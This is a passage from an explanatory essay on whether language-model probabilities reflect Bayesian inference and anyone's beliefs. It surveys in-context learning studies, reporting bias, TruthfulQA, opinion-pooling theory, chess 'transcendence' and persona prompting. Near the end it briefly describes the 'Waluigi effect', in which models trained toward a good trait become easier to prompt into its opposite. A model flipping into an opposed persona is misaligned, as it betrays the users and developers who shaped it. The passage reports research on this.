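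Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind learned from examples in the prompt, but not when the hidden concepts were removed from the training data. However, the order of the examples affected the networks' accuracy, which the theory doesn't explain.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) directly challenged the Bayesian account of in-context learning, using data such as coin flips, where the order carries no information. A Bayesian predictor that treats the order as uninformative should give the same forecast, on average, whether it predicts the next flip directly or first generates some further flips and then predicts the one after. After 50 observed flips, most models passed this test when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often did not. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. Falck and colleagues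 conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that such failures are a matter of degree, which can be measured by the extra prediction loss. In their tests, models' probabilities were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the prompt. They trace the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each token's position.

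Researchers also disagree about where the errors come from. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule on coin flips and go wrong mainly because they start from poor priors. Samanta and colleagues found errors in the size of the updates. The smaller models they tested updated too little, while the larger ones often pushed their forecasts towards 0 or 1 when the flips didn't justify it. These results suggest that models usually update in the right direction, but not reliably by the right amount.

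Personas are closer to simulated authors than coin biases are, so an experiment with personas bears more directly on the mixture. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They measured the probability that the model's next "Yes" or "No" would match the persona. A formula with only two hypotheses, the persona and everything else, predicted these probabilities in conditions left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98.

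Adding a persona's characteristic pattern to the activations shifted the results as a change in the prior would, which is some evidence that the mixture weights correspond to something inside the model. But to fit the data, Bigelow and colleagues had to let each new example count for less than the one before, whereas independent examples of equal strength would each multiply the odds by the same factor.

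Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, set a stricter standard, under which a model should act as Bayes' rule requires, represent the right probabilities internally, and use them to reach its answer. In their task, the model had to infer a traveller's preferences from earlier choices and recommend flights. Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, matched that assistant 84% of the time. Linear probes recovered approximate prior and updated probabilities from the model's middle layers, and altering these representations changed its recommendations to some extent.

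The original Gemma model chose little better than chance among the three flights, and the probes found no such probabilities in it. Pretraining had not given it usable probabilities over travellers. Pretraining may still give models usable probabilities over authors, because guessing who wrote a web page helps predict its text far more than guessing which flight someone would like.

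## Do the probabilities follow what speakers believe or only what they write?

In the example about brains, careful writers answered "Yes" with probability 0.05 and repeaters with probability 0.8. Those figures describe what each group writes, but people don't always write what they believe or show how confident they are. A base model learns only from the writing, so its probabilities reflect people's beliefs only to the extent that the writing does.

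### From a fact to a sentence

Before a fact reaches a page, someone has to form a belief about it, decide to write about it and choose the words. For a yes-or-no claim, let P(*b*) be the share of people whose credence in the claim is *b*, *s*(*b*) the chance that such a person writes about it, and *y*(*b*) the chance that they then write "Yes". The share of texts with "Yes" is

P("Yes") = Σ P(*b*) *s*(*b*) *y*(*b*) / Σ P(*b*) *s*(*b*),

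and a model that fits the text perfectly learns this number.

Beliefs can differ from the facts because people's evidence is noisy, one-sided or missing. Wagner and Abend consider a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" in proportions based on a 2022 survey of American adults: 80% for round, 10% for flat and 10% for not sure. Its probabilities would describe public opinion quite well, but it would answer that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten.

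The decision to write can distort the picture even more. Suppose that 10% of a town believes a rumour and half of the believers post about it, while only 2% of the other residents bother to deny it. The probability of "Yes" is then

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74,

although nine residents in ten reject the rumour.

People's wording can hide how confident they are. If every art historian who writes about a certain painting is 70% confident that Vermeer painted it, but each writes "Vermeer painted it", the training text contains only that assertion. The model then learns a probability near 1, although none of the historians is that confident. It would learn the same probability if they were all 55% confident or all 99% confident, because they would write the same sentence.

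The model would learn 0.7 only if the historians named Vermeer 70% of the time and someone else the rest of the time. In general, according to Wagner and Abend, a text probability reliably matches the chance of an event only if the writers' estimates are correct and they choose what to assert at random, in proportion to those estimates. A writer who wants to be right as often as possible will always assert the more likely option.

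If the historians' confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of such attributions are correct. A model that gives each one a probability near 1 is therefore badly overconfident about who painted the works, even though it predicts the text almost perfectly. Calibration tests would miss this if they used only questions with settled answers, because informed writers rarely have to guess at those.

Some historians write "probably by Vermeer", which puts their doubt into the text. But the probability of the word "probably" measures how often people hedge, not how unsure they are. Hedging also adds to the many ways of expressing the same meaning.

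### What people leave out

People seldom mention what everyone takes for granted, a habit researchers call reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) point out that "green banana" appears about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Writers presumably leave out "yellow" because readers will assume it. A model that gives "green banana" the higher probability is correctly predicting the text of books, but this doesn't show that it represents most bananas as green.

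To measure the effect, Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. In the books, a colour word came before the names of objects with one typical colour only 5.6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects that come in any colour, such as cars. The language models they tested, which were small by later standards, matched the book counts more closely than they matched people's ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the counts and 0.40 with the ratings.

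Larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, used the same objects and prompts of the form "It is known that most bananas have the color". After five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model chose the typical colour for 82% of single-colour objects and Google's PaLM for 81%. Choosing the most common colour in the books matched the typical colour for only 44%.

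So a model can learn a fact that people seldom state, but the models' probabilities may still have followed text. People who write "most bananas are" usually continue with "yellow", even if people who write about a particular banana more often mention green. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how words such as "most" affect what follows. PaLM scored only 53% without the five examples, so the model had the information, but the prompt had to make clear what sort of text was wanted.

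### False sentences that nobody believes

People write much false text without believing it. Novelists describe vampires they don't believe in, and liars believe the opposite of what they write. Copying also repeats a claim without adding people who believe it. If 60 websites copy one careless author's claim and 40 writers check it and deny it, a model trained on those pages learns to give the claim a probability of 0.6, although only one of the 41 people made it.

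Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested how much of this material appears in models' answers. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire "in real life", the largest GPT-3 model generated advice to invite the vampire in and then stake them. It also generated the claim that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

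Larger models were less truthful, which was a striking result at the time. GPT-3's score fell from 37% at 350 million parameters to 20% at 175 billion, while a person with internet access scored 94%. Lin and colleagues argue that a model that predicts web text better also predicts popular falsehoods better. To support this, they changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those versions.

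The scoring makes the decline look worse than it was. "I have no comment" counted as truthful, and small models often gave useless answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14% to 18%. Lin and colleagues had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which lowered its score. However, truthfulness also fell with size in a separate family of models that was not used to choose the questions.

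The downward trend did not last. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including one that OpenAI had trained on human preferences and one that could search the web. These models were considerably more truthful, and on a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest of them improved with size again. The 2021 scores are therefore no guide to current assistants, whose developers do far more post-training.

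### One coin, several correct probabilities

Wagner and Abend (2025, revised May 2026) argue that researchers confuse three tasks. A model can estimate how often people write something, give the best single response, or estimate the chance of an event. Each task has its own ideal output, so a probability that is right for one can be wrong for another.

For their biased coin, with its 0.6 chance of heads, the ideal probability of the word "heads" depends on who is writing:

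| Writer | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| A witness who honestly reports every toss | 0.6 |
| A witness who reports every tails but only half of the heads | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43 |
| Someone who has not seen the toss and wants to guess correctly | 1 |

The coin is the same in every row, and only the first row gives its true bias.

A small change in the prompt can change the model's task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the ideal probability of "are" is the fraction of sentences beginning this way in which "are" comes next. If a prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the ideal probability of "are" is close to 1, as long as "are" is the most common continuation.

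Researchers often call a trained assistant badly calibrated when it gives its answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Wagner and Abend consider this a category error, because a model trained to give the best response should not spread its probability to reflect doubt. This would explain why tuned models tend to be overconfident. But training also penalizes moving too far from the pretrained model, so the probabilities may end up somewhere between the two targets and have no clear meaning under either.

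### Whose stated probability is it?

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability as part of its answer, such as "60%", and using that number instead of the token probabilities. Someone asked for the chance of heads is most accurate when they report their real estimate, which isn't true of someone asked to guess the result. Wagner and Abend admit that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated and that the method is awkward for long outputs. But they think better models and further training can correct these faults, whereas token probabilities measure something different to begin with.

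Stating a number removes the distortion caused by flat assertion, but it does not settle whose estimate the number is. A base model predicts "60%" as it predicts any other text. If an article by a sceptic reaches the words "I would put the chance that this is a Vermeer at", the model should predict the sceptic's figure, perhaps 10%. In a dealer's catalogue, the same words might lead to 95%. If the prompt doesn't show which of them is writing, the model should divide its probability between the two figures, which again gives a mixture of authors.

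Wagner and Abend treat each response as the act of an agent whose beliefs the prompt implies, so by their own analysis the stated probability is right only if that agent's estimate is right. In a chatbot, that agent is at least nominally the Assistant. Developers could reward the Assistant for stating probabilities that prove accurate, which would tie its numbers to what actually happens and make them useful forecasts. That would not settle whether the numbers are the model's credence or only the Assistant's.

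### Recovering meaning from what people write

Although text is a distorted record of belief, a model can learn more from it than habits of speech, at least if the speakers are idealised. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove this in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They treat a body of text as written by speakers in many different belief states, so the probability of a text is a weighted average over those states. This is the mixture formula with belief states in place of authors.

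The goal is to recover entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

Their simplest speakers pick at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose equal numbers of speakers believe that John has no cats, exactly one and exactly two, and the only available sentences are "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A speaker who says "two cats" believes there are two, so is equally likely to say "a cat" or "two cats" next. A speaker who says "a cat" may believe there is one cat or two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 by Bayes' rule, so the next sentence is "two cats" with probability 1/6 and "a cat" with probability 5/6. In general, one sentence entails another exactly when a speaker who has said the first is as likely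 to add the second as to repeat the first. An observer could therefore work out the entailments from the probabilities alone.

Real people don't speak at random, so Merrill and colleagues extend the proof to speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice held that people do. If $ marks the end of a text, sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when

P(*xy*) / P(*x*$) = P(*yy*) / P(*y*$).

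The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping at *x*, and the right side compares saying *y* twice with saying it once. When *x* entails *y*, adding *y* after *x* is as redundant as repeating *y*.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that speakers say only what they believe, which allows honest mistakes but excludes lies and most fiction. It also assumes that each belief state is a complete description of the world as the speaker takes it to be. A speaker therefore can't be 70% confident of something, so the problem of flat assertion doesn't arise. Finally, the imagined listener absorbs everything at once, so speakers have no reason to repeat anything.

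The language model also has to be perfect. The formula uses the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, which is so rare that ordinary training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate. Counting sentences directly is also impractical. Merrill and colleagues estimate that for ten-word sentences this would take about 10¹⁷ sentences, roughly ten million times GPT-3's training data.

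Even complete success would recover only the relations between sentences, not whether the sentences are true. Someone who learns that "two cats" entails "a cat" still doesn't know whether John has any cats. Entailment does constrain credences, because a consistent believer must be at least as confident that John has a cat as that he has two, but it doesn't determine how confident to be in either.

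*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, the formula distinguished entailment from its absence well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Redundant sentences, which should have been unlikely, tended to be more likely than others.

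To find out why, Merrill and colleagues looked for redundant sentences in books, news and reviews. Between 0.2% and 1.9% of the sentences they checked followed from the five before them, far more than the theory allows. About 44% of these were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. Errors in the models' estimates could also have contributed to the reversal, but models that predicted text better generally showed the reversal more clearly.

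The models had therefore learned something about meaning from the ways people combine sentences. But anyone who relied on the original account of speakers would have sorted most of the pairs backwards. Working out people's confidence from a model's probabilities also requires an account of how people express confidence, and a mistake in that account could be just as misleading.

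## Is the mixture an averaged opinion, and does anyone hold it?

The mixture formula is a weighted average, and statisticians and philosophers studied weighted averages of people's probabilities long before language models existed. A model's 0.575 for "Yes" may not be the average opinion of its possible authors, because what they write can differ from what they think. Even if it is their average opinion, it may not be an opinion that anybody holds.

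### Two ways to combine opinions

In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, three epidemiologists give probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 that polio will be eradicated by 2030. A linear opinion pool multiplies each person's probability by a weight and adds the results:

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X).

No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights give 0.5. If the third epidemiologist works less directly on polio and gets a weight of 1/5, while the others get 2/5 each, the pool gives 0.46. Elkin and Pettigrew trace the method to a 1961 paper by Stone, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) calls it the prevalent way to merge forecasts.

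A geometric pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. It raises each person's probability for an outcome to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1 across all outcomes. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' probabilities give 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 against, which rescale to 0.49 and 0.51.

Researchers usually choose between such rules by asking which general conditions each one satisfies. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early results. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy two particular conditions. The first, called eventwise independence, is that the pooled probability of a claim depends only on people's probabilities for that claim. The second is that if everyone's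 probabilities are identical, the pooled probabilities match them.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, say eventwise independence is useful in practice because it prevents manipulation of the agenda. Nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. Geometric pools lack this protection. Suppose two forecasters each give "no rain" a probability of 0.5, but one thinks heavy rain is likelier than light rain and the other thinks the reverse. A geometric pool over "rain" and "no rain" keeps "no rain" at 0.5, but splitting "rain" into "heavy rain" and "light rain" raises the pooled probability of "no rain" slightly.

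### Two speakers and two claims

Linear pools fail two other conditions, as a small example shows. Speaker 1 gives claims A and B a probability of 0.9 each, and Speaker 2 gives them 0.1 each. Both speakers consider the claims independent, so each multiplies the two probabilities to get the probability that both claims are true.

| | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 | Equal linear pool | Equal geometric pool |
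|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The linear pool gives A a probability of 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5, and B the same. If the claims were independent in the pool, both would be true with probability 0.25, but the pool gives 0.41. The claims are therefore dependent in the pool, even though both speakers think that B has no bearing on A. Results by Laddaga in 1977 and by Lehrer and Wagner in 1983 show how common this is. When two people agree that two claims are independent, a linear pool preserves that independence only if one person has all the weight or both people give the same probability to at least one of the claims.

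The geometric pool keeps A and B independent here. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, note that it always does so with two events but can fail to with three. Dietrich and List question whether a pool should preserve every agreed independence, since some agreed independences reflect no insight into causes.

The other failure is that the result can depend on whether we pool before or after learning something. Suppose both speakers learn that B is true. Neither changes their probability for A, because they consider the claims independent, so pooling their new opinions with equal weights gives A 0.5. If we pool first and then condition on B, we get 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same result in both orders only in special cases, such as when everyone gave B the same probability beforehand.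 Geometric pools always give the same result in both orders, and in this example it is 0.5.

Someone who bets according to the linear pool and keeps the weights fixed can be made to lose money whatever happens. Before learning about B, they will pay $82 for a bet that pays $100 if A is true, with a refund if B is false. They will also accept an even $16 bet that B is true. If B turns out true, their probability for A is now 0.5, so they will sell the first bet for $50, losing $32 on it and winning $16 on the other. If B turns out false, they get the refund but lose the second bet, so they lose $16 in either case.

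The cure is to let the weights change. Raiffa showed in 1968 that the two orders agree if each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they had given to the evidence, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Speaker 1's weight becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the pooled probability of A becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is the same rule by which text changes the weights on simulated authors. A mixture with Bayesian weights is therefore coherent over time, while a pool with fixed weights generally is not.

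Elkin and Pettigrew use Raiffa's result to defend linear pooling. In their example, Daniel is confident that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, Fang doubts it, and the newspaper reports that she won. They argue that Daniel's opinion about today's race should now count for more than Fang's, so we should not require the weights to stay fixed.

### What the weights reward

Daniel was given extra weight because he was right about a fact, whereas simulated authors, as in the brain example, are given it for predicting the text. Let A be "the moon landings were staged" and B be "the government is hiding alien spacecraft", and suppose each speaker asserts a claim with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If a page asserts B, Speaker 1's weight rises to 0.9, and the probability that the page will also assert A rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The new probability is a good forecast of the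 page, but the only new evidence behind it is that somebody asserted B.

People who pool expert opinions usually want the weights to mean something else. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, describe weights based on past performance and weights based on how close the experts' opinions are to one another. They warn that past success does not always predict future success, and that measuring it requires knowing what happened. Pretraining checks what happened only to the extent that later text reports it.

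Even so, a model that fits the text can also be right. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a mixture of two sources can outperform both only if, averaged over the questions, the source more likely to be writing about a question also tends to be the better one on it. Lawyers write much of the text about law and are usually right about it, so a mixture that favours them on legal questions may do better than any single writer. The people who write most about moon-landing hoaxes, however, may be the least reliable.

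Changing the weights from question to question has a price, though. Dietrich and List point out that if experts get different weights for different claims, the pooled probabilities may not add up. A language model is exposed to this problem because each question is a new text that may suggest different authors. Suppose the wording "Is A true?" makes Speaker 1 80% likely to be answering, while "Is A false?" makes Speaker 2 80% likely. The probability of "Yes" to the first question is

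0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The probability of "Yes" to the second question is also 0.74, because Speaker 2 is 90% confident that A is false. The two probabilities add up to 1.48, a larger mismatch than in the fusion example, although each forecast is correct for its own text.

### When answers stand in for credences

So far the speakers have asserted claims as often as their confidence warrants. Without that assumption, a mixture of answers and a pool of credences are different averages:

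mixture of answers: Σₐ wₐ P("Yes" | *a*)

pool of credences: Σₐ wₐ Crₐ(A).

Here wₐ is the weight on author *a*, and Crₐ(A) is that author's credence in A. The averages match for every choice of weights if and only if every author answers "Yes" with a probability equal to their credence. Otherwise, the averages match only when the differences cancel out.

Authors who are completely certain and say what they think meet the condition, because their credence and their probability of saying "Yes" are both 0 or both 1. Less certain authors meet it only if they choose their answers at random in proportion to their confidence. Those who simply assert whichever answer they think is more likely do not meet it.

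Suppose the two speakers answer in that flat way, so that Speaker 1 always says "Yes" and Speaker 2 always says "No". The probability of "Yes" to A is still 0.5, which happens to match the pool. But the probability of "Yes" to both claims is 0.5, compared with 0.41 in the pool, and a "Yes" to A is certain after a "Yes" to B. If Speaker 1's credence in A were only 0.6, the pool's probability for A would fall to 0.35, while the probability of "Yes" to A would stay at 0.5.

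A pool of credences is easier to recover when speakers state probabilities. Suppose two equally likely speakers honestly report credences of 90% and 10%. A good predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the weighted average of the answers is 50%, which is a true linear pool. But neither speaker would write "50%", so sampling one answer from the predictor would never produce it.

### Is it nobody's opinion?

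Neither speaker has a credence of 0.5 in A, just as no family has 1.8 children. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which everyone in a group adopts as their own opinion, from a compromise, which people use only when acting for the group. The people who might have written a web page have reached neither a consensus nor a compromise.

Sampling makes the 0.5 look even less like an opinion. It amounts to choosing a speaker according to the weights and giving that speaker's answer. Half of the answers then come from someone confident of A and half from someone confident of the opposite, so no answer expresses uncertainty between the two.

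This shows that 0.5 is neither speaker's opinion. It leaves open whether the group, or someone outside it, could hold that opinion.

### Is it the group's opinion?

Elkin and Pettigrew survey several accounts of what it takes for a group to believe something. Margaret Gilbert holds that the members must be jointly committed to believing it as a body, and Raimo Tuomela holds that the members who act for the group must jointly accept it. A board of directors can do either, but the writers of a training corpus are mostly strangers who have agreed on nothing. On both accounts, they have no group belief for the model's probabilities to describe.

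Other philosophers treat group belief as a sum of members' beliefs, which suits a pool better. Alvin Goldman imagines 100 museum guards, of whom 20 believe that Albert is planning a theft, 20 believe that Bernard is, and 20 believe that Cecil is. Sixty guards believe that some guard is planning a theft, and Goldman argues that the group is justified in believing it too. Jennifer Lackey objects that a majority also rejects each accusation, so under majority rule the group would believe that a guard is planning a theft while clearing all three suspects.

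Averaging credences avoids this contradiction. If each of the 60 is certain of one culprit and the other 40 are certain that there was no theft, a linear pool assigns a probability of 0.2 to each suspect being guilty and 0.6 to a theft having occurred. So a pool can at least be a consistent summary of a group's opinions at one time.

The difficulty returns when the group learns something. Elkin and Pettigrew consider a company board that is liable for an injury if the board's credence that its product would cause one was above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the board's two directors have both seen a test result. If we pool their opinions and then condition on the result, the board's credence is 0.82 and it is liable. If the directors update first and we average their new opinions equally, the credence is 0.5 and the board isn't liable. Averaging the new opinions with Bayesian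 weights would give 0.82 again, but those weights amount to a view about which director to trust, and neither director need hold that view.

A linear average is also a poor summary of what a group knows. Dietrich and List describe climate experts who each start with a much lower probability for an event and raise it to 0.9 because of separate private evidence. Their combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9, but the linear average of their probabilities is still 0.9. Dietrich and List conclude that linear averaging can be justified as a way to represent people fairly, but not as a way to follow the evidence. The weights a language model gives to different writers aren't fair in this sense either, because nobody set them to count writers equally.

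### Can a mixture outplay its members?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a chess model trained on a mixture of players can outperform all of them, which would be surprising if the mixture were only a summary of its members. They trained models of about 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players up to a maximum rating, a measure of playing strength. The training text included the moves and result of each game, but no ratings or rules.

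At a temperature near zero, the models limited to players rated 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model limited to players rated 1500 did not surpass them.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every player is equally likely to have made each move, so a perfect model's probabilities are the plain average of the players'. They prove that if the model samples at a temperature of 1, its average result is the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's. At very low temperatures, the model instead picks the most probable move, which works like a vote among the players.

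Suppose the players in some position find the one good move 40% of the time and otherwise spread their choices evenly over six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the good move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the good move, because each blunder has a probability of only 0.1. But if the other 60% of choices all go to the same blunder, the model always plays that blunder at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a vote, removing errors that differ from player to player but reinforcing the ones they share.

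The chess data broadly fit this explanation. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The engine's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Moves varied less in the 1500 group's games, which may be why that model had less to gain. Zhang and colleagues could measure this variation only in positions that occurred often, mainly openings and endgames.

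Abreu and colleagues followed this up using facts instead of moves. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated writers a mix of true and false versions, and trained GPT-2 on the writers' text. When 100 writers each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' own.

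In another experiment, each question required two facts that no single writer knew together, such as where a person was born and who governs that place. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of these questions correctly, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple shortcut got 20%. None of the writers could answer the questions, so no vote among them could have given the model's correct answers. A network trained to imitate many people can therefore combine their information in a way that the plain mixture formula doesn't describe.

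This does not make the result a group opinion. Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature can improve on a single player who knows the best moves but sometimes moves at random. In that case, the vote is among one person's own attempts. Choosing the top answer also discards the probabilities, so a narrow lead and a near-certainty produce the same move. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it isn't evidence of new reasoning.

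Outplaying weak players is also a modest achievement. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a later chess model that won 163 of 200 games against Zhang and colleagues' 1500 model and lost only 7. Its makers also fine-tuned a related version, rated about 1890, separately on the moves of each of 14 famous players. Most of the fine-tuned models predicted their player's moves slightly better, but each stayed within 40 points of the original rating. Training the network to imitate a grandmaster did not make it as strong as one, so a simulated author can be weaker than the real one as well as stronger.

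### Would the members choose to be pooled?

A group might count as an agent if its members do better together than apart. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) develop a theory of this kind in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, where a model may be composed of subagents, each a probability distribution over outcomes. They define a subagent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, because training also rewards log probability. A subagent gains from pooling if its average welfare is higher when outcomes are drawn from the pooled distribution than from its own.

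Consider the two speakers and claim A alone. On its own distribution, Speaker 1's average welfare is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33.

Speaker 1's welfare under the equal pool is 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 ≈ −1.20, and Speaker 2 loses just as much. Lee and colleagues prove that no linear pool can make one member better off without making another worse off. A member's welfare in the pool can never exceed the weighted average of what all the members get alone, so anyone who gains must have started below that average. Someone else must then have started above it, and that member loses.

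With a geometric pool, the same impossibility holds for two subagents and two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes every subagent can gain. Suppose two subagents assign three outcomes the probabilities (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.9, 0.02, 0.08). Their equally weighted geometric pool is about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041). Each subagent's average welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360 because the pool gives more probability to the outcome they both favour.

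Lee and colleagues also use geometric pools to analyse the "Waluigi effect", the reported tendency of models trained to have a good trait to become easier to prompt into the opposite. They prove that at least one opposed component must gain weight if a benevolent component gains enough weight, the overall distribution stays close to the original, and no other component on the benevolent side loses weight.

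These theorems are about distributions, and whether they describe real models is an open question. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be written as a geometric pool of any number (two or more) of distinct subagents. Geometric pools therefore have the same problem as mixtures of authors, which is that one distribution can be split in many ways. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the components need not match any identifiable persona or circuit in a trained model.

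The definition of welfare also fits aims better than opinions, because giving an earthquake a probability of 0.9 is no reason to want one. The theorem suggests that a linear mixture of conflicting characters is a poor candidate for a unified agent, but it doesn't show whether the mixture's probabilities are anyone's beliefs.

### Is it the pooler's opinion?

A listener who does not know which speaker is talking can have a credence of 0.5 that the next answer will be "Yes", and can update it coherently because the weights are the listener's own credences about who is speaking. Unlike the other two answers, this one explains why the weights should follow Bayes' rule and why the probability can differ from every speaker's. It also fits a predictor such as Andreas's network, which carried information about the type of author and used it.

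However, the listener's 0.5 is a credence about what someone will say. It becomes a credence in A only if the listener would adopt the speaker's credence, whoever the speaker is, and is unsure only about who is speaking. Someone choosing between two trusted doctors may be in that position, but someone reading a page about moon-landing hoaxes usually isn't.

A listener who doesn't simply defer can treat other people's opinions as evidence. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts this approach, called supra-Bayesian, with averaging. Pennock and Wellman give the rule, which for a single claim is

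P(A | opinions) ∝ P(opinions | A) × P(A).

The listener starts from their own credence in A and asks how likely these opinions would be if A were true, and how likely if it were false. The result need not resemble an average. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which it matches a geometric pool, which they describe as restrictive.

Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.02 that the moon landings were staged. If the two speakers would say the same things whether or not the landings were staged, their answers are no evidence either way. The listener can forecast "Yes" with a probability of 0.5, raise that to 0.82 after reading the sentence about spacecraft, hear "Yes", and still have a credence of 0.02 that the landings were staged.

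Now replace the speakers with an investigator who would say "Yes" with probability 0.9 if the landings were staged and 0.1 if they were not. The forecast for "Yes" is then

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12,

and hearing "Yes" would raise the listener's credence in the claim to about 0.16.

The 0.5 therefore makes most sense as a pooler's forecast of what people will say. A predictor could forecast the two original speakers perfectly from their habits alone, without any view about the moon landings. It would also need some estimate of what happened to forecast the investigator.

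## How do prompts and personas shift the probabilities?

A user can change the 0.575 probability that a model assigns to "Yes" by changing the prompt. In the mixture formula, a prompt can shift the weights on authors and the weights on states of the world. Users also explicitly tell chatbots to play a part, which is harder to fit into the formula.

### Three ways to move an answer

The question in every prompt below is whether Lake Tanganyika is deeper than Lake Baikal. The two prompts in each pair differ only in one line above the question.

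| What the pair isolates | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the author | "Quiz answers from Class 4B" | "Quiz answers from the Geography Department" |
| Evidence about the world | "Survey ships have measured both lakes." | "Survey ships have measured both lakes: Baikal 1,642 m, Tanganyika 1,470 m." |
| An instruction to play a part | "Answer the question." | "Answer the question as a ten-year-old would." |

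No pair is perfectly clean, since someone who quotes depths to the metre is probably also a careful writer.

Telling a model to play a child gives it no evidence about who wrote the page or what the correct answer is. After such an instruction, a base model should expect an imitation of a child, which may differ from what a real child would write. A trained assistant follows the instruction largely because post-training rewarded it for following instructions. In both cases a performer is playing the child, and a performer who knows the answer has to decide whether the child would know it. The mixture formula can treat "an adult imitating a child" as another kind of author, but then we can't assume that the model's answers as a child are its predictions of what real children would say.

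### How examples build up a persona

Example answers in a persona's voice are evidence about the author. In the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the formula that predicted the results was

log odds of the persona = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *am*.

Here *N* is the number of examples, *b* is the log odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how much less each later example counts. The last term is the effect of steering, which adds the persona's pattern to the activations with strength *m*.

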